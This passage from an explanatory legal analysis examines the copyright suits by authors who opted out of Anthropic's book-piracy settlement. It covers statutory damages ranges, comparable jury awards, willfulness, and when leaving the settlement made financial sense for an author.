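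Anthropic has counterclaimed, asking the Massachusetts court to declare its copying of Gilbert's book fair use. It also says it halted a training run in 2022 to remove the LibGen and PiLiMi books, which is consistent with its statement in the settlement that no commercial model used those files. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* (2026) reports that motions for a ruling without trial are due by 26 November 2027, four weeks after the Shakespeare deadline. The next ruling on Anthropic's pirated library might therefore come in the suit by Gilbert, who has no lawyer.

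### What a ruling in one suit would mean for the others

A decision by Pitts in one of the California suits would not formally bind the plaintiffs in another, but he is unlikely to decide the same legal question differently for two groups of authors. For example, if he held in Cambronne that authors need to identify a completed upload, the Shakespeare plaintiffs would probably lose on the same point unless their complaint gave more detail. Rulings about particular contracts or registrations would matter much less to plaintiffs in the other suits.

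An appeal could have a larger effect, because a Ninth Circuit ruling on fair use in any of the six California suits would bind Pitts in all of them. An appeal in Gilbert's suit would go to the First Circuit, whose decisions Pitts could find persuasive but would not have to follow.

Final judgments also carry more risk for Anthropic than for the authors. If Anthropic defeats one author, the others can still argue their cases because they were not parties to the first case. But if Anthropic loses a fully litigated issue, such as whether its library was fair use, other authors could invoke *Parklane Hosiery* to try to stop it from arguing that issue again. Courts are less likely to allow this if courts have reached inconsistent results.

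## How much money is at stake

The Shakespeare plaintiffs are suing over 875 works. If they won on every one, the law would normally allow total damages from $656,250 to $131.25 million, and a jury would have little guidance in choosing an amount in that range.

### How the law sets an award

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act (U.S. Code, 2025) lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000, but the minimum stays at $750. If the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, the award can drop to $200.

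Instead of statutory damages, the authors could claim their actual losses plus Anthropic's profits from the infringement. They would first have to connect Anthropic's revenue to the infringement, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Polar Bear v. Timex* (2004). After that, they would have to prove only the gross revenue, and Anthropic would have to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from something else. Given Anthropic's revenue, such a claim could be large, but it would be very hard to show that the company earned money because it had one particular novel among millions. The authors will therefore almost certainly choose statutory damages.

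An owner gets one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. The previous law, from 1909, based damages on the number of copies or performances. According to ARL (2008), an association of research libraries, the Copyright Office proposed in 1961 to allow a single award for a whole lawsuit. Copyright owners opposed this, and in 1963 the Office changed its proposal to one award per work.

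Extra owners and extra registrations don't increase the award either, according to the official notes to the section on GovInfo, the government's document site. Some plaintiffs could therefore receive less than they claim. In the original *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement*, the thriller writer Joe Konrath claims up to $2.85 million for six works that he withdrew from the settlement and 13 "additional" ones. But five titles, including *Cherry Bomb* and *Timecaster*, are on both lists, which leaves 14 different works and a maximum of $2.1 million.

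Personal finance writer Lynnette Khalfani-Cox lists *Your First Home* twice and makes separate claims for different editions of some of her other books. Anthropic could argue that an updated edition is a derivative work, which the law counts together with the original for this purpose. If the amended complaint repeats these entries, the true number of works is somewhat below 875.

Suing three defendants probably doesn't triple the maximum, although the authors suggest that each could owe $150,000 per work. The law allows only one award per work against infringers who are jointly and severally liable, each of whom can be made to pay the whole sum. Defendants who are liable separately can face separate awards, as the copyright scholar William Patry points out in *Several liability and statutory damages* (2007). But in *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed only one award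 per work when one infringer shared liability with all the others. Anthropic would presumably share liability with its founders Amodei and Mann for downloads they arranged on its behalf.

### Where the $75 million comes from

The $75 million in the headlines is the maximum possible award, at $150,000 for each of 500 works. To get it, the authors would have to win on every book, convince a jury that every infringement was willful, and receive the full $150,000 each time.

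| Award per work | 500 works | 875 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $375,000 | $656,250 |
| $3,000, the approximate settlement rate | $1.5 million | $2.625 million |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $15 million | $26.25 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $75 million | $131.25 million |

The maximum could also fall before trial. If the authors lost their claims over all 75 works whose ownership or opt-outs Anthropic disputes, it would drop by $11.25 million, to $120 million.

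The novelist Kiki Swinson has 23 works in the suit. If all of them were on the Works List, the settlement she turned down would have paid about $69,000 for them, before costs and any publisher's share. If she wins at trial, she could receive up to $3.45 million, but the ordinary minimum is $17,250, a quarter of the settlement amount.

### What juries have awarded

Under the statute, the court awards the amount it "considers just", with no set formula. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York listed the usual considerations: the infringer's state of mind, the money it saved or earned, the owner's lost revenue, deterrence, the infringer's cooperation in providing evidence, and how both sides behaved. The Ninth Circuit similarly lets juries consider punishment and deterrence as well as compensation.

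The authors' lost sales were tiny, since Anthropic would have needed only one copy of each book, and this supports a low award. But Anthropic saved itself years of buying or licensing books, and a jury might award more to discourage other AI companies from pirating books.

Earlier juries have awarded very different amounts, even on the same facts. Record companies sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, over 24 songs she had shared through the file-sharing program Kazaa. In 2007, the first jury awarded $9,250 per song. The judge ordered a new trial because he had given that jury a wrong instruction, and the second jury awarded $80,000 per song. He cut this to $2,250, the record companies refused the lower sum, and a third jury awarded $62,500. He cut that to $2,250 as well, but in 2012 the Eighth Circuit restored the first jury's figure, for a total of $222,000.

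In *Sony v. Tenenbaum*, a jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student in Boston, to pay $22,500 for each of 30 songs. The trial judge thought the total of $675,000 was unconstitutional and cut it by 90 percent. The First Circuit reversed her decision because she had not first considered ordinary ways of reducing a verdict. Another judge then left the jury's original award in place, and the First Circuit upheld it in 2013.

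Both appeals courts used a test from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). In that case, the Supreme Court said that a penalty set by statute violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". It approved $75 penalties against a railroad that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents. The test favors plaintiffs, so Anthropic can't count on a court to reduce a large jury award to the Shakespeare authors just because copies of their books were cheap.

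Two larger cases against businesses are also useful comparisons. C. Elvin Feltner's television stations kept showing programs after losing the licenses for them, and a judge awarded $20,000 for each of 440 episodes. The Supreme Court ruled that Feltner had a right to a jury, and the jury then awarded $72,000 per episode. In the *Cox* case, the jury awarded $1 billion, or about $99,830 for each of 10,017 songs. The appeals court threw out the damages in 2024, and the Supreme Court later rejected the remaining basis for holding Cox liable.

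| Case | Jury's award per work | Final award per work | 875 works at the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capitol v. Thomas-Rasset* | $9,250, then $80,000, then $62,500 | $9,250 | $8.1 million |
| *Sony v. Tenenbaum* | $22,500 | $22,500 | $19.7 million |
| *Columbia v. Krypton* (Feltner's stations) | $72,000 | $72,000 | $63 million |
| *Sony v. Cox* | $99,830 | None | None |

Most large cases settle before a jury decides on damages, but the record companies' case against LimeWire, a file-sharing company, reached a damages trial. The companies sought statutory damages on more than 9,500 of the roughly 11,000 recordings in dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011). They wanted a separate award for each user who had shared a song, but the judge held that they could get only one award per recording.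 LimeWire settled during the trial for $105 million, or slightly under $10,000 for each recording in dispute.

The awards that survived against Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum were both below $30,000 per song, even though the juries had found willful infringement. This suggests that $150,000 is a poor guide to what a jury will award. But jurors may have sympathized with individuals who could never pay, and Anthropic won't get that sympathy. *Krypton* is probably the more worrying precedent for Anthropic, since it involved a business and the Ninth Circuit upheld the award.

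### Whether the infringement was willful

A jury could award more than $30,000 per work only if it found that the infringement was willful. The internal messages about LibGen and the engineers' comparison of the two pirate collections are strong evidence that Anthropic knew what kind of sites it was using.

Anthropic's best defense against a finding of willfulness is that it believed in good faith that the copying was fair use. The Ninth Circuit accepted this defense in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), provided the belief is reasonable. In 2021, no court had ruled on training language models with books. Judge Chhabria later excused Meta's downloads from the same kind of pirate library, which makes it harder to call such a belief unreasonable.

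Legal advice from the time might be the most convincing evidence that Anthropic's leaders actually held this belief. If Anthropic relies on that advice, it will probably have to give up the confidentiality of its conversations with its lawyers, including any warnings they gave.

In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the evidence did not support a jury's finding that Zillow, a real estate website, had willfully infringed a photography company's pictures. Zillow had received the pictures from brokers and listing services that said they had the rights. Anthropic has a weaker good-faith defense because nobody running LibGen could have given it a believable assurance of that kind.

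If fair use fails, the evidence seems to favor a finding of willful infringement for books from LibGen and PiLiMi. It is weaker for authors whose books were only in Books3. A finding of willfulness would allow a higher award but not require one, so a jury could still choose $750 per work.

### When opting out pays

An author deciding whether to leave the settlement had to compare a nearly certain payment with a gamble. The minimum chance of winning that makes the gamble worthwhile is:

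*author's share of the settlement payment ÷ (award × fraction left after the lawyers' fee × author's share of what remains)*

The table assumes a settlement payment of $3,000 per book and a lawyers' fee of 40 percent of any award, though the actual fee agreement is not public. It leaves out expenses, taxes and delay. In the middle column, the author and publisher divide the settlement and the award in the same proportions, so the split does not affect the comparison. In the last column, the publisher would take half of the settlement but none of the award, which is what Gilbert says his contract with Wiley provides.

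| Award per book | Chance needed, same split | Chance needed, author keeps the whole award after fees |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $3,000 | Never worthwhile | 83% |
| $9,250 (Thomas-Rasset) | 54% | 27% |
| $22,500 (Tenenbaum) | 22% | 11% |
| $30,000 | 17% | 8% |
| $150,000 | 3% | 2% |

With the same split, any award below $5,000 leaves the author worse off than the settlement, even if the author is certain to win. If the award would be the maximum of $150,000, a chance of winning of just over 3 percent is enough to match the settlement on average, so leaving looks sensible to almost anyone who considers only the maximum.

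An estimate of an author's chance of winning has to account for every way she could lose. For illustration, if she has an 80 percent chance of getting past the time limit, a 90 percent chance of proving ownership, and a 60 percent chance of defeating the fair use defense, her overall chance is 43 percent. She would then need an expected award of about $11,600 if she won, almost four times the settlement payment. An award like the one in Tenenbaum would be more than enough, but one like that in Thomas-Rasset would fall short.

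Delay makes leaving the settlement less attractive. A trial is unlikely before the spring of 2028, and appeals could take years after that. If the author were paid three years later than under the settlement and discounted the money by 5 percent a year, the chance of winning she needed at $22,500 would rise from 22 to about 26 percent.

The court can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. That would increase what the authors keep if they win, but if they lose, Anthropic could ask them to pay its fees. Neither award is certain, because judges don't grant fees automatically and both sides have serious legal arguments about Anthropic's defense.

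The authors may also have to give up a lot of time. The three class representatives in Bartz answered extensive requests for evidence, gave depositions and traveled to several hearings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge awarded each of them $15,000 for this work. Charles Graeber, who has two books in the settlement, told Veltman that he had passed up many jobs and was "much poorer for this settlement". Class members who only filed a claim avoided this work, but every Shakespeare plaintiff has an individual case, and Anthropic can ask to question each of them.

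An author with more books can justify this effort more easily, but still needs the same chance of winning under the formula. Having more books also doesn't spread the risk much, because Swinson will probably lose on all 23 works if Judge Pitts holds that the library was fair use.

Leaving the settlement was therefore a reasonable risk for an author with many books, clear ownership and a favorable publishing contract. It was much harder to justify for an author with one book, unless that person wanted a court to hear the case or objected to the settlement on principle.

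### What a large verdict would do

Anthropic could easily pay the maximum, about 0.16 percent of its $81.3 billion share offering. The music publishers' suit is a much larger threat on paper, at $3 billion, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. A judge has since dismissed part of that suit for now.

Supporters of a large award would say that the settlement let Anthropic take the books first and pay later, at a price it could afford. A company that expects to pay only a manageable price if caught has little reason to ask permission. The Supreme Court held in *F. W. Woolworth v. Contemporary Arts* (1952) that courts can award statutory damages to discourage infringement, even when the infringement caused no provable loss and earned no profit.

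Critics can reply that Anthropic has already paid far more than it saved by not buying the books. If a legal copy of each listed book had cost $10, they would have cost about $4.8 million in total, and the settlement is more than 300 times that. According to the order approving the settlement, $3,000 is about ten times the most that a rejected settlement over Google's book scanning would have paid per book. If they won the maximum damages, the owners of 875 works would get almost 9 percent as much as the owners of roughly 482,000 works are sharing, for the same downloads. Nothing suggests that Anthropic harmed Swinson's books more than the novels of a similar writer who stayed in the class.

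The award per book could matter well beyond this suit, though the critics are right that the maximum would be out of proportion to any one author's loss. If a jury awarded $22,500 per work and courts upheld it, the same rate across the Bartz list would have cost Anthropic about $10.9 billion. Lawyers for authors would use that figure in negotiations with other AI companies, which would then have more reason to buy the books they use. Such an award could also make class settlements harder to reach, because more authors would opt out and wait for a jury.
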